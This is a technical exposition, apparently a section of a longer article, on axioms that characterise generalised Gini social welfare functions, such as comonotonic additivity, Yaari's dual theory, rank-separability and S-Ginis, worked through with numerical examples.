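The restriction to comonotonic distributions is needed to allow any concern for inequality, although it may seem fussy given the reason for the axiom, which was that whatever two policies have in common should not matter.

With two people and weights of 1/4 on the better off and 3/4 on the worse off, (1, 1) scores 1 and (3, 0) scores 0.75, so (1, 1) is better. Adding (0, 3) to both gives (1, 4), which scores 1.75, and (3, 3), which scores 3, so the ranking reverses. This happens because the addition removes the inequality in (3, 0) but creates inequality in (1, 1). If the extra 3 units go to the first person instead, the distributions become (4, 1) and (6, 0), which score 1.75 and 1.5, so the original ranking holds.

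Here z must be comonotonic with both distributions, not just one. An equal distribution such as (1, 1) is comonotonic with every distribution, including (3, 0) and (0, 3), but those two are not comonotonic with each other.

Suppose now that a ranking satisfies additivity for all distributions, along with anonymity. The distributions (10, 4, 1), (4, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 4) are equally good by anonymity. Starting from (10, 4, 1) + (10, 4, 1) + (10, 4, 1), replace the second copy with (4, 1, 10) and the third with (1, 10, 4). By additivity neither replacement changes how good the sum is, so

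(30, 12, 3) ~ (15, 15, 15)

Starting with levels a third as large gives (10, 4, 1) ~ (5, 5, 5). The same procedure, with n reorderings for n people, shows that every distribution is exactly as good as an equal division of its total. By monotonicity, a distribution with a larger total is then better, so the only rule left is the utilitarian sum. Balasubramanian credits a result of this kind to a 1977 paper on utilities by d'Aspremont and Gevers.

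When the numbers are utilities, unrestricted additivity means that shifting the zero point of each person's scale separately would not affect any ranking. We could still compare the sizes of people's gains but could not say who is worse off, because that would depend on where each person's zero was set. Balasubramanian calls this "a very bizarre requirement" and objects that many proofs of utilitarianism depend on it. Comonotonic additivity avoids the difficulty by allowing only additions that preserve people's order.

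### Dropping one axiom at a time

The six axioms are independent, so dropping any one of them allows a ranking that no generalised Gini function produces. The table covers the two halves of the ordering axiom separately.

| Axiom dropped | A ranking that then gets in | How it breaks the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Generalised Lorenz dominance | (10, 4, 1) and (6, 5, 3) have no ranking |
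| Transitivity | x ≽ y if either the mean or the minimum is at least as high in x | (10, 4, 1) ties with (6, 5, 3) and with (6.2, 5.1, 3.1), but the last is better than (6, 5, 3) |
| Continuity | Leximin | (2, 1.1), (2, 1.01), (2, 1.001) and so on all beat (5, 1), but their limit (2, 1) loses to it |
| Monotonicity | The lower the absolute Gini index, the better | (1, 1, 1) ties with (9, 9, 9) |
| Anonymity | Weights 1/4 and 3/4 when the first person is richer, 1/3 and 2/3 when the second is | (3, 0) scores 0.75 and (0, 3) scores 1 |
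| Pigou–Dalton principle | The median | (10, 4, 1) beats (10, 3, 2) |
| Comonotonic additivity | The geometric mean | (3.5, 3.5, 3.5) beats (10, 4, 1), but after everyone gains 1 unit it loses |

Leximin, the best-known ranking that continuity excludes, compares the worst-off people first and moves on to the next worst off only if there is a tie. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, describes the wider family to which it belongs. A "generalised leximin" divides the ranks into groups, compares the weighted sums of levels in the first group, and turns to the next group only to break ties. With one rank in each group this is ordinary leximin, and with all the ranks in a single group it is a weighted sum. For three people, one could compare the combined levels of the two worst off and use the best-off person's level only as a tie-breaker. This differs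 from the function that gives the best-off person a weight of 0 and the other two 1/2 each only where that function is indifferent. The tie-breaking rule ranks (10, 4, 1) above (8, 4, 1), while the weighted function ranks them equally. If only weak monotonicity is required, continuity therefore forces a planner who gives the richest person no weight to ignore that person's gains even when nobody else's level changes.

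The entry for anonymity depends on how one defines a transfer. If a Pigou–Dalton transfer can go no further than halfway, as in Bossert and Dutta's definition, the ranking in the table respects every transfer but still favours one of the two people. Dalton's wording also allowed transfers that reverse two people's positions. Under that wording, moving 3 units from the first person to the second turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), which must be at least as good. Moving them back shows that (3, 0) must also be at least as good as (0, 3), so the two are equally good. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so anonymity follows. In a later version of their paper, Bossert and Dutta replace anonymity and the transfer principle with the single axiom of strict Schur-concavity, which implies both.

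Without the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, the other axioms still produce a weighted sum of ranked levels, but the weights can come in any order, so the largest could go to the richest person or to someone in the middle. Balasubramanian calls this unrestricted class "uninteresting and even arbitrary" and finds it ethically interesting only when the worse off have the larger weights. But Balasubramanian also has doubts about using the transfer principle to justify such weights. The principle requires a planner to care that the total stays the same while levels move between people, which seems odd for someone who rejects the sum as a measure of welfare.

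### Weymark's original theorem

The six axioms describe a welfare ranking, but Weymark's 1981 theorem was about absolute inequality indices. It had no monotonicity axiom, so its weights are ordered but need not be positive.

The absolute index A = μ − W has the right properties for an inequality index as long as the weights in W add up to 1 and never decrease from richest to poorest, even if some are negative. For example, three times the absolute Gini index measures absolute inequality as well as the index itself, since it ranks all distributions the same way. But if A is the absolute Gini index, the matching welfare function for three people, W = μ − 3A, has weights of −1/3, 1/3 and 1. It gives (10, 4, 1) a score of −1, which drops to −1.33 if the richest person's income rises from 10 to 11. A planner with this welfare function would prefer to destroy some of the richest person's income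 even if nobody else gained.

Adding monotonicity to the axioms excludes such planners and changes little else. Without it, the ranking is still linear on sorted distributions, but the proof has to use indifference surfaces because some distributions may have no equal-equivalent income of zero or more.

Some people would question monotonicity when the numbers are incomes. Balasubramanian thinks it debatable whether a society where one person has a great deal and everyone else has almost nothing is better than one where everyone has almost nothing. The weak form of the axiom lets a planner rank the two equally, by giving the richest person a weight of zero, but does not let the planner prefer the second.

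In 2005 Thibault Gajdos and Weymark restated the result as a theorem about welfare rankings and extended it to distributions of several attributes, such as income, health and education. Under a further assumption that separates the attributes, the ranking is found by applying a generalised Gini function to each attribute across people and then combining the scores.

### How far the income-source argument reaches

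The argument from sources has practical appeal for incomes, since a government could compare wage policies without data on dividends. The welfare score of total income is also the sum of the scores of its sources, if people rank in the same order in every source.

The reason given for the axiom, that "what is common to both policies should not matter", is broader than the axiom, though. It applies to a means-tested benefit as much as to dividends, and accepting it for all income sources leaves only the utilitarian sum. To avoid this, one has to add that what matters is people's total income, and that a common source can affect the comparison by changing who is worse off than whom. If the dividends had gone to the low earners as (0, 2, 6), total incomes would have been (4, 4, 7), with a score of 39/9 instead of 27/9.

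Once total income is what matters, it is less obvious why a source of income common to both policies should affect the choice only if it changes the order of people, since it can also widen the gaps between them enormously without reordering anybody. Suppose a reform changes wages from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 1.3), so that the richest person loses 2 units and the poorest gains 0.3. With the Gini weights, the score falls from 15/9 to 14.5/9, so the planner rejects the reform. Now suppose the richest person also has 1,000 units of dividends under both policies. The choice is between (1004, 2, 1) and (1002, 2, 1.3), and comonotonic additivity requires the planner to reject the reform again. Many people would think 2 units is too much to take from someone with 4 to give 0.3 to someone with 1, but would see nothing wrong with taking it from someone with 1,004, and holding both views is inconsistent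 with the axiom.

Balasubramanian makes a related objection to axioms that preserve rankings when all incomes rise by the same amount or in the same proportion. Equality might reasonably matter more, relative to average income, in a sufficiently affluent society than in a poor one. Under the geometric mean, by contrast, a given gap matters less as incomes rise. Comonotonic additivity excludes both attitudes, because adding the same amount to every income is one of the additions it covers. The income-source argument shows that this neutrality lets a planner judge one source at a time, but it gives no reason to prefer neutrality to either attitude.

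The argument does not carry over from incomes to utilities, because the same dividend adds different amounts of utility depending on what else a person has. If utility is the logarithm of income, 6 units of dividends add 0.92 to the utility of someone with wages of 4 and 1.10 to that of someone with wages of 3. In the first wage example, the best-off person earns 4 under one policy and 3 under the other. The dividends are the same under both policies but add different amounts of utility, so comonotonic additivity for utilities does not apply.

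An argument from measurement is too weak to justify the axiom for utilities. If the zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary but the same for everyone, then adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, should not change any ranking. Comonotonic additivity is a much stronger condition, because it also covers unequal additions. The mean minus half the standard deviation meets the measurement condition and, for three people, the first five axioms, yet it is not a generalised Gini function. It scores (3, 3, 0) at 1.29, below (1.4, 1.4, 1.4) at 1.4. When the first person gains 3 units in both distributions, the scores are 1.78 for (6, 3, 0) and 1.69 for (4.4, 1.4, 1.4), so the ranking reverses although nobody's position has changed.

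Drawing on Michael Morreau and Weymark (2016), Sakamoto doubts that the argument from measurement justifies even keeping the ranking unchanged when everybody gains the same amount. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of 100 and 500 yen are the same as incomes of 1 and 5 dollars, so a sensible ranking should not depend on the currency. That doesn't mean the ranking should stay the same when everybody's purchasing power rises a hundredfold. Similarly, moving the zero of a utility scale is different from making everybody better off. A planner can ignore a change of zero and still care whether the people at the bottom are desperate or merely less comfortable than others. Sakamoto objects that rank-weighted sums respond to relative inequality but not to how low the lowest levels are.

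Moving to utilities weakens the complaint about affluence. If extra income does less for the rich, their utilities already reflect this, and taking 2 units of income from someone with 1,004 barely lowers that person's utility. Balasubramanian accepts that stating the theorem for utilities avoids the objections to the income version. But a planner must then be able to compare the sizes of different people's gains in utility. Sakamoto points out that a Pigou–Dalton transfer has no meaning without such comparisons. The planner must also accept comonotonic additivity as an ethical judgement in its own right, since neither the sources of income nor the arbitrariness of the scale justifies it. Menahem Yaari, and later Elchanan Ben Porath and Itzhak Gilboa, derived the same functions from other axioms.

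## Other axioms that lead to the same functions

Comonotonic additivity is hard to defend for utilities, and for incomes it requires more than the argument from income sources supports. Several economists have derived the generalised Gini functions from other starting points, including choice under risk and the measurement of utility.

### Distributions as lotteries

Someone who doesn't know which income in the distribution (10, 4, 1) will be theirs faces a lottery with one chance in three of each. A theory for ranking lotteries can therefore also be used to rank income distributions. According to Gajdos, Atkinson came to inequality this way, after reading a draft of Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's work on risk.

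John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms for expected utility, the standard theory of risk. The central axiom, independence, concerns mixtures of probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a sure 3 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. Now let a coin toss decide whether they get 10 outright or the option they chose. The sure 3 becomes an even chance of 10 or 3, and the gamble becomes a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of nothing. Independence requires that they still prefer the first.

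The Gini function violates this axiom. For two people, (3, 3) scores 3 and (10, 0) scores 2.5. Mixing in a sure 10 corresponds to adding two people with 10 to each group. The ranking then reverses, because (10, 10, 3, 3) scores 4.75 and (10, 10, 10, 0) scores about 5.63. David Newbery proved in 1970 that adding up a utility of each person's income cannot reproduce the Gini index's ranking of distributions.

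Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk, published in 1987, keeps the idea of independence but mixes incomes instead of probabilities. Mixing two distributions means ordering each from best off to worst off and averaging the incomes at each rank. A half-and-half mixture of (10, 4, 1) and (8, 1, 0) is (9, 2.5, 0.5). Under Yaari's axiom, mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change the preference between them.

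Yaari's axiom is comonotonic additivity in another form. Take any sorted x, y and z. Mixing x and y half and half with z gives (x + z)/2 and (y + z)/2. Mixing x + z and y + z half and half with a distribution in which everybody has nothing gives the same two results. Under the axiom, neither mixture changes the ranking, so x + z and y + z rank the same way as x and y. Conversely, comonotonic additivity implies that multiplying two distributions by the same fraction preserves their ranking, as in Weymark's proof. Adding the remaining fraction of z to both also preserves the ranking and gives Yaari's mixtures.

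The resulting score is a rank-weighted sum whose weights come from a single function f, which rises from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1:

W(x) = Σ [f(i/n) − f((i − 1)/n)] xᵢ

Here f(i/n) is the combined weight of the i best-off people. If f(p) = p, every weight is 1/n and the score is the mean. If f(p) = p², the weights are the Gini weights for any number of people, and an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth only 2.5. If f is convex, meaning its slope never falls as p rises, each person's weight is at least as large as that of anyone better off.

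In an expected-utility ranking, the curvature of the utility function represents both how much less an extra unit of income is worth to a rich person and how much the planner dislikes inequality. Gajdos describes a paradox that Bengt Hansson found here. For a given distribution of incomes, a less curved utility function gives a lower Atkinson index, although it implies wider gaps in well-being between rich and poor. Yaari's theory separates the two roles, because an extra unit of income at a given rank is worth the same at every income level and f alone expresses the attitude to inequality.

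Rank weights can also express some views that expected utility cannot. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2005), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou–Dalton Condition*, consider people who accept that inequality has fallen, with the total unchanged, only if no gap between any two people has widened. A planner who adds up utilities of income and approves all changes that reduce inequality in this sense must have a concave utility function, and therefore approves every Pigou–Dalton transfer as well. A planner who uses rank weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, from the best off down, also approves all such changes, but counts a transfer from the richest to the middle person as a loss. These weights fit Yaari's theory but are not generalised Gini weights, so the transfer principle remains a separate judgement.

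In *A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* (1988), Yaari applied the theory to a policymaker whose preferences he proposed to infer from the tax system. He assumed that governments impose an equal sacrifice on everybody, and the proposal works only if they do. If the weight at rank i is aᵢ, a tax of t on that person lowers welfare by aᵢt, so the weights must be inversely proportional to the taxes. Taxes of 15, 5 and 3 on three people, for example, would reveal the Gini weights, since 15 × 1/9, 5 × 3/9 and 3 × 5/9 are all equal. The proposal also breaks down if the poorest pay nothing, because no weight makes a tax of zero an equal sacrifice.

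### Dividing a fixed total

Ben Porath and Gilboa (1994), in *Linear measures, the gini index, and the income-equality trade-off*, start by ranking only distributions with the same total. Under their main axiom, the ranking of two distributions stays the same if the same amount moves between the same two neighbouring ranks in both, as long as the transfers leave the order of people unchanged.

An example with three people and a total of 15 shows why this axiom produces weights. Any sorted distribution can be built from (15, 0, 0) by passing money down one rank at a time. To reach (10, 4, 1), the richest person passes 5 to the middle one, who passes 1 on to the poorest. To reach (8, 4, 3), the amounts are 7 and 3. Each distribution therefore corresponds to a pair of amounts, here (5, 1) and (7, 3), and the axiom requires that adding the same amount to the same entry of two pairs preserve their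 ranking. With continuity, the planner must then rank pairs by a weighted sum, c₁ times the first entry plus c₂ times the second.

The coefficient c₁ equals a₂ − a₁, the value of moving a unit from the best-off person to the middle one, and c₂ equals a₃ − a₂. If transfers from a better-off to a worse-off person never lower welfare, neither coefficient is negative, so the weights never decrease from a₁ to a₃. Weymark (1995), in *An alternative proof of Ben Porath and Gilboa's generalized Gini characterization theorem*, gives a different proof of the result for a fixed total.

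A ranking of distributions with the same total fixes only the differences between weights, up to a common scale. It does not say how much equality a larger total is worth. Ben Porath and Gilboa therefore extend their axioms to all distributions and again obtain a linear function. For a planner whose ranking at each total agrees with the Gini index, welfare is a combination of total income and the index. The index must be the absolute one, since dividing by the mean would make the function non-linear. For a group of fixed size, this amounts to

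W = μ − λA

where A is the absolute Gini index and λ is the rate at which the planner trades average income for equality. The distribution (10, 4, 1) has a mean of 5 and an absolute Gini of 2, so it is as good as giving everybody 4 if λ is 1/2, 3 if λ is 1, and 2 if λ is 3/2. At λ = 3/2 the richest of three people has a weight of zero, and a higher λ would make it negative.

The Gini ranking itself needs a stronger transfer axiom. Transferring a given amount from one person to the person one rank below must have the same effect wherever in the order it happens. Gajdos identifies this axiom as the key to the characterisation of the index. For three people it means c₁ = c₂, so the weights rise in equal steps.

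Transfers are more natural to consider than income sources when thinking about redistribution, and a planner can assess the axiom without deciding whether growth is worth some inequality. But the axiom, like every generalised Gini function, ignores how far apart the two people's incomes are.

### Separability within a rank order

A ranking is separable if people who are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Gajdos uses an example with three people, listed in a fixed order, not by income. The first person has nothing in both (0, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 1). Under separability, anyone who prefers (0, 0, 5) must also prefer (1, 0, 5) to (1, 1, 1), since only the unaffected person's income has changed. But this change makes the second distribution perfectly equal, and a planner could reasonably switch to preferring it. The Gini function switches in this way, scoring the original pair 5/9 and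 4/9, and the new pair 8/9 and 1.

In 1988 Udo Ebert weakened separability to allow this. Under his version, which Sakamoto calls rank-separability, a planner sorts the distributions and may ignore only the ranks at which they agree. The planner must therefore rank (10, 4, 3) against (8, 6, 3) the same way as (10, 4, 1) against (8, 6, 1). The axiom does not apply to Gajdos's example, because the unaffected person's gain changes the order.

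If there are at least three people and the ranking is continuous and always favours a gain to one person with no loss to others, rank-separability implies that welfare has the form

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where each rank has its own increasing function. The mathematical tool is a theorem by Gérard Debreu about additive rankings, applied to sorted distributions. It also covers the Atkinson family, which adds up a power or the logarithm of every income, and the Kolm–Pollak family, which adds up −e^(−cx) for some positive c. What separates the families is which changes to all incomes leave rankings alone, and whether ranks can count differently.

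| Change to all incomes that leaves rankings alone | Ranks may count differently | All ranks count the same |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by the same factor | Rank-weighted sum of powers or logarithms | Atkinson |
| Adding the same amount | Rank-weighted sum of −e^(−cx) | Kolm–Pollak |
| Both | Rank-weighted sum of incomes | Sum of incomes |

With the transfer principle, the left-hand entry in the bottom row becomes the generalised Gini family. The right-hand entry agrees with a result that Gajdos attributes to Kolm. Under full separability, no single welfare function yields both a relative index unaffected by proportional changes and an absolute index unaffected by equal additions. The plain sum is only a trivial exception, because both its indices are always zero.

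The theorem also shows which parts of the generalised Gini formula come from caring about rank and which come from linearity. The earlier reform takes 2 units from the richest person and gives 0.3 to the poorest, and a planner with the Gini weights must reject it at both (4, 2, 1) and (1004, 2, 1). A second planner raises every income to the power 0.8 before applying the same weights. At (4, 2, 1) this planner also rejects the reform, because the richest person's term, with weight 1, falls by 1.29 and the poorest person's, with weight 5, rises by only 1.17. At (1004, 2, 1) the richest person's term falls by only 0.40, so the second planner accepts. The second planner's ranking satisfies rank-separability and the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, and it does not change when every income is multiplied by the same factor. It fails only the condition that adding the same amount to every income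 leaves rankings unchanged.

### Utilities on a common scale

When the numbers are utilities, the argument from measurement supports both conditions in the bottom row, because the zero and unit of the common scale are arbitrary. Sakamoto calls the two conditions together cardinal full comparability.

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers combined it with full separability in 1978. They showed that, given anonymity, a mild equity condition and the requirement that a change is an improvement if someone gains and no one loses, the ranking must be either the utilitarian sum or leximin. Sakamoto considers this close to an impossibility theorem, since the sum gives no weight to distribution and leximin gives none to totals. Replacing full separability with rank-separability and adding continuity gives rank-weighted sums. The transfer principle then requires more weight on lower ranks.

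A numerical example shows why the functions gᵢ have to be straight lines. Suppose a planner judges that (4, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0). Multiplying by 4 and by 7 gives

(16, 0, 0) ~ (4, 4, 0) and (28, 0, 0) ~ (7, 7, 0)

Multiplying by 3 and then adding 4 to everyone gives (16, 4, 4) ~ (7, 7, 4). The worst-off person has 4 on both sides, so by rank-separability the planner can lower that level to 0, which gives (16, 4, 0) ~ (7, 7, 0). Therefore

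(16, 4, 0) ~ (28, 0, 0)

Raising the middle person from 0 to 4 is thus worth as much as raising the best-off person from 16 to 28. Since (16, 0, 0) ~ (4, 4, 0), it is also worth as much as raising the best-off person from 4 to 16. These two successive gains of 12 to the best-off person therefore have the same value. Rescaling and shifting the example gives the same result for gains of any size from any starting level, so g₁ is a straight line. Similar steps show that the functions for the other ranks are also straight lines.

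For two people, the measurement condition is enough to give a rank-weighted sum, without separability. If (1, 0) is as good as (a, a), then multiplying both distributions by the gap between the two people's utilities and adding the lower utility shows that any distribution is as good as one that gives both people the lower utility plus a times the gap. This common utility is a weighted sum with weight a on the better off and 1 − a on the worse off.

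With three people, the measurement condition is not enough without separability. The mean minus half the standard deviation also meets that condition, and it ranks (3, 1.3, 1.3) above (3, 3, 0). But if the best-off person has 100 instead of 3, the order reverses, and (100, 3, 0) ranks above (100, 1.3, 1.3). Rank-separability rules out this reversal by requiring that the best-off person's level make no difference to a choice that affects only the other two. It is easier to consider than comonotonic additivity because it concerns one rank at a time and doesn't depend on incomes having sources. It is still an ethical judgement, and someone who thinks that great wealth at the top changes how much the inequality below it matters has no reason to accept it.

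The measurement condition is also open to question. Sakamoto objects that it treats a real change in everyone's well-being like a change of scale. If the planner instead fixes a unit and a reference point, and adjusts rankings only when these change, the functions gᵢ no longer have to be linear. Sakamoto shows that the resulting class of functions can respond both to people's relative position and to how badly off they are in absolute terms. It approximately includes prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits the lower a person's well-being is, and sufficientarianism, which gives priority to people below a threshold.

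### Comparing changes in welfare

Governments often want to know which of two countries has made more progress, and this requires comparing changes. Bossert and Dutta measure the change from one distribution to another as the difference between their welfare scores. The sizes of these differences therefore matter, as well as the order of the scores. Squaring positive scores would preserve their order but could reverse a comparison of changes. A rise from 1 to 2 is larger than a rise from 3 to 3.9, but after squaring, the first becomes a rise of 3 and the second a rise of more than 6.

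Bossert and Dutta define dominance between changes by adding up the gains rank by rank, starting with the worst off. Suppose country A moves from (10, 4, 1) to (11, 5, 3) and country B from (6, 5, 3) to (9, 5, 4). The gains, from the worst off up, are 2, 1 and 1 in A and 1, 0 and 3 in B, so the running totals are 2, 3 and 4 in A and 1, 1 and 4 in B. A's totals are never smaller, so A's change dominates B's. Bossert and Dutta prove that one change dominates another exactly when every generalised Gini function with strictly increasing positive weights gives it at least as large a welfare gain.

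The theorem resembles the one for generalised Lorenz dominance. All increasing Schur-concave functions agree with the dominance ranking of levels, but only the linear ones agree with the ranking of changes, even under a stricter test that requires A's gain to be at least as large at every rank. Suppose B goes from (10, 4, 1) to (13, 6, 2) and A goes from (13, 6, 2) to (16, 8, 3). The gains are 3, 2 and 1 in both countries, so each change dominates the other and a compatible welfare function must score them equally. The Gini function gives 14/9 for both, but the sum of logarithms gives about 1.36 for B and 0.90 for A. The score of (13, 6, 2) must be halfway between those of the other two distributions, and the same holds for any two sorted distributions and their midpoint. The function must therefore be linear on sorted distributions, and strict Schur-concavity requires larger weights for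 poorer ranks.

Bossert and Dutta see this as a "forceful argument" for the generalised Ginis. The argument depends on the assumption that equal gains at the same rank are equal progress, wherever each country started. Someone who thinks that one more unit for the poorest person matters more when that person has 1 than when they have 2 will reject the dominance condition.

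## Axioms that narrow the choice of weights

Weymark's axioms leave n − 1 weights open for a group of n people. They also do not connect the weights for one group size with those for another, so a planner could satisfy them by using maximin when n is even and the mean when n is odd. Economists have narrowed the choice with further axioms about population size, groups within the population and Lorenz curves.

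### One series for every population

Comparing a country's incomes in two different years usually means comparing populations of different sizes. The simplest way to link the weights is to fix one endless series a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ a₃ ≤ …, with a₁ above zero, and use its first n terms for a group of n people:

W(x) = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Economists call these functions single-series Ginis. The Gini function uses the series 1, 3, 5, …, the mean uses 1, 1, 1, …, and Do and Usunier's weights for recommendation platforms use 1, 2, 3, …. Maximin has no such series because the best-off person would need a positive weight when alone but zero weight once anyone poorer joined.

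*An axiomatization of the single-series Ginis* (Bossert 1990) derives these functions using a condition on high-income groups. If each of the few best-off people receives their group's equal-equivalent income, the score of the whole population must not change. With the Gini weights, for example, the top two people in (10, 4, 1) have an equal-equivalent income of (10 + 3 × 4)/4 = 5.5, and (5.5, 5.5, 1) scores 3, the same as (10, 4, 1).

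The condition holds here because the top two people's weights are in the ratio 1:3 whether or not a third person is present. Conversely, a rank-weighted sum can meet the condition for every high-income group only if adding a poorer person does not change the ratios between the existing weights, in which case the same series of weights can be used for every n. Without assuming a rank-weighted sum, Bossert's theorem shows that single-series Ginis are the only welfare functions for variable populations that yield both a relative and an absolute inequality index with this property.

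The same replacement does not work for the poor. The bottom two people in (10, 4, 1) score 1.75 as a pair, but replacing both their incomes with 1.75 lowers the score of the whole distribution from 3 to 2.67. A planner who wants to summarise the poor by one figure instead can number people from the worst off up and fix a series of decreasing weights in that order. Bossert found parallel results for these "illfare" rankings. Either condition would help a statistical office that wanted to replace an income group with one number. It is less clear why justice should require this for the rich and not the poor, or the reverse.

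### Copying the population

Merging two villages that each have incomes (10, 4, 1) gives two copies of that distribution, (10, 10, 4, 4, 1, 1). A ranking is replication invariant if x is at least as good as y exactly when m copies of x are at least as good as m copies of y. For generalised Gini functions, copying then does not change the score either. If (10, 4, 1) is as good as (3, 3, 3), two copies of it must be as good as six people with 3 each.

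The Gini function has this property, scoring the merged village at 108/36 = 3, the same as each village alone. The series 1, 2, 3, … lacks it, because it scores (10, 4, 1) at 3.5 but the merged village at only 3.29. A planner using this series would prefer the unequal incomes to an equal income of 3.4 in each village separately, but would prefer the equal income once the villages were merged.

Replication invariance alone leads to Yaari's formula, in which the i best-off of n people have a combined weight of f(i/n). Combining it with a single series leaves one number to choose. To see this, let S(n) be the sum of the first n terms, scaled so that S(1) = 1. In a group of n, the best-off person has a share 1/S(n) of the total weight. After m-fold copying, that person's m copies occupy the top m ranks among mn people and have a combined share of S(m)/S(mn). The two shares must be equal, so

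S(mn) = S(m) × S(n)

The only functions with this property that never decrease are powers, S(n) = n^δ. Suppose, for example, that S(2) = 4. Then S(2ᵏ) = 4ᵏ for every k. Since 3¹² lies between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, S(3)¹² lies between 4¹⁹ and 4²⁰, which puts S(3) between 8.98 and 10.08. Higher powers of 3 narrow the range further, until only 9 is left. The weight at rank i is therefore proportional to

aᵢ = i^δ − (i − 1)^δ

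These weights never decrease with rank when δ is at least 1. Donaldson and Weymark (1980) introduced the family, often called the S-Ginis, in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*.

When δ is a whole number, the score is the expected lowest income among δ people drawn at random with replacement. The chance that all of them are among the i best off is (i/n)^δ, so the chance that the poorest person drawn has rank i is (i/n)^δ − ((i − 1)/n)^δ, which is the weight at rank i.

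| δ | Weights for three people, best off first | Score of (10, 4, 1) | Relative inequality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1/27, 7/27, 19/27 | 57/27, or about 2.11 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.00002, 0.017, 0.983 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

As δ grows, the draws become almost certain to include the worst-off person, and the score approaches that person's income, as under maximin. A single judgement fixes δ. With two people, (12, 0) is as good as each person having 12/2^δ, so a planner who judges it as good as (3, 3) must choose δ = 2, and one who judges it as good as (1.5, 1.5) must choose δ = 3.

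The two population axioms also settle how much average income to give up for equality, which Ben Porath and Gilboa's axioms leave open. Their functions, the mean less λ times the absolute Gini index, are all replication invariant, but they form a single series only if λ is 0 or 1. With λ = 1/2, the weights are in the ratio 3:5 for two people and 2:3:4 for three, so the top two people's relative weights change when a third person is added. A planner who finds λ = 1/2 reasonable has little reason to abandon it to satisfy a rule about summarising the incomes of the rich.

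Dropping replication invariance allows other series. In *A single-parameter generalization of Gini based on the 'metallic' sequences*, Subramanian derives weights from number sequences like the Fibonacci numbers, with the ordinary Gini index as a special case. A series that begins 1, 2, 3, 5 violates replication invariance. Its first two terms add up to 3, so the first four would have to add up to 9, but they add up to 11.

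### The worst-off member of each group

Another way to choose weights is to ask which groups of people matter. Gajdos builds on a formula by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that rewrites a rank-weighted score as a weighted sum of the welfare of every possible group in the population. A group's welfare is the income of its worst-off member, and its weight depends only on its size.

Three people form three groups of one, three pairs and one trio. In (10, 4, 1), the lowest incomes are 10, 4 and 1 for the single people, 4, 1 and 1 for the pairs, and 1 for the trio. The Gini function gives each single person a weight of 1/9, each pair 2/9 and the trio nothing:

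(15 + 2 × 6 + 0 × 1)/9 = 3

With δ = 3, the weights are 1/27, 6/27 and 6/27, and the score is (15 + 36 + 6)/27 = 57/27.

Random draws explain these numbers. Two draws can pick the same person twice in one way or a given pair in two orders, but they can never pick three different people. Three draws can pick one given person in one way, exactly two given people in six ways and three given people in six ways. In general, the weight on a pair is f(2/n) − 2f(1/n), and the weight on a trio is

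f(3/n) − 3f(2/n) + 3f(1/n)

For the Gini function, f(p) = p², and the weight on a trio is (9 − 12 + 3)/n² = 0 for every n. Larger groups also have zero weight, so the Gini function can be written using only individuals and pairs. Gajdos proves more generally that groups with more than k members have zero weight for every population size exactly when f is a polynomial of degree k or less.

He also gives a series of axioms, (A1), (A2), (A3) and so on, that lead to these polynomials if f is smooth enough:

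- Under (A1), taking 1 unit from anybody lowers welfare by the same amount. This gives the mean.
- Under (A2), which is Ben Porath and Gilboa's transfer axiom for the Gini ranking, moving 1 unit down one rank has the same effect everywhere.
- Under (A3), transfers may matter more further down, but the effect must grow at a steady rate.

A precise version of (A3) requires that taking 1 unit from each of two people who are two ranks apart, and giving both units to the person between them, lowers welfare by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. With four people and δ = 3, the weights on ranks 1 to 4 are 1, 7, 19 and 37, all divided by 64. Taking from ranks 1 and 3 to give to rank 2 changes welfare by (−1 + 14 − 19)/64, and taking from ranks 2 and 4 to give to rank 3 changes it by (−7 + 38 − 37)/64. Both equal −6/64. With δ = 4, the weights are 1, 15, 65 and 175, all divided by 256, and the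 losses are 36/256 and 60/256, which violates (A3).

Each axiom implies the next, so a planner can stop wherever the demand for uniformity seems reasonable. Stopping at (Ak) still leaves k − 1 free coefficients, because f is then a polynomial of degree k with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If the planner also wants a single series, only the functions with δ = 1, 2, …, k remain.

Gajdos describes the choice in terms of envy. Suppose three people have incomes (1, 1, 0). Under the Gini function, raising the poorest person's income to 1 adds 5/9 to welfare, made up of 1/9 for the person's own income and 2/9 for each of the two pairs the person belongs to. The person's total envy is then the sum of their envy toward each of the other two. Gilboa and Schmeidler suspected that it should be more than this sum, since the poorest person can complain that "Everyone is better off than I am". A positive weight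 on the trio accounts for this extra complaint. With δ = 3, the same increase in income adds 19/27 to welfare, of which 6/27 comes from the trio.

### The range of several draws

Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, also go beyond pairs. Their n-th order Gini deviation is the expected gap between the highest and the lowest of n random incomes, divided by n. Dividing this deviation by the mean gives the n-th order Gini coefficient. With two draws, the deviation is the absolute Gini index. Three draws give the same index, because the range of any three numbers is half the sum of the three gaps between them, so the new family first differs from the absolute Gini index at four draws.

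Four axioms lead to weighted sums of these deviations:

1. The index is the expected value of some fixed function of a finite number of random draws.
2. Changing the sign of every income leaves the index unchanged.
3. The index of a sum of two comonotonic distributions is the sum of their indices.
4. Small changes in incomes cause only small changes in the index.

The condition on draws limits group size, as Gajdos's condition does, because k draws cannot involve more than k people. Symmetry, the condition on signs, separates these indices from the S-Ginis by requiring gaps among the rich to count exactly as much as the matching gaps among the poor.

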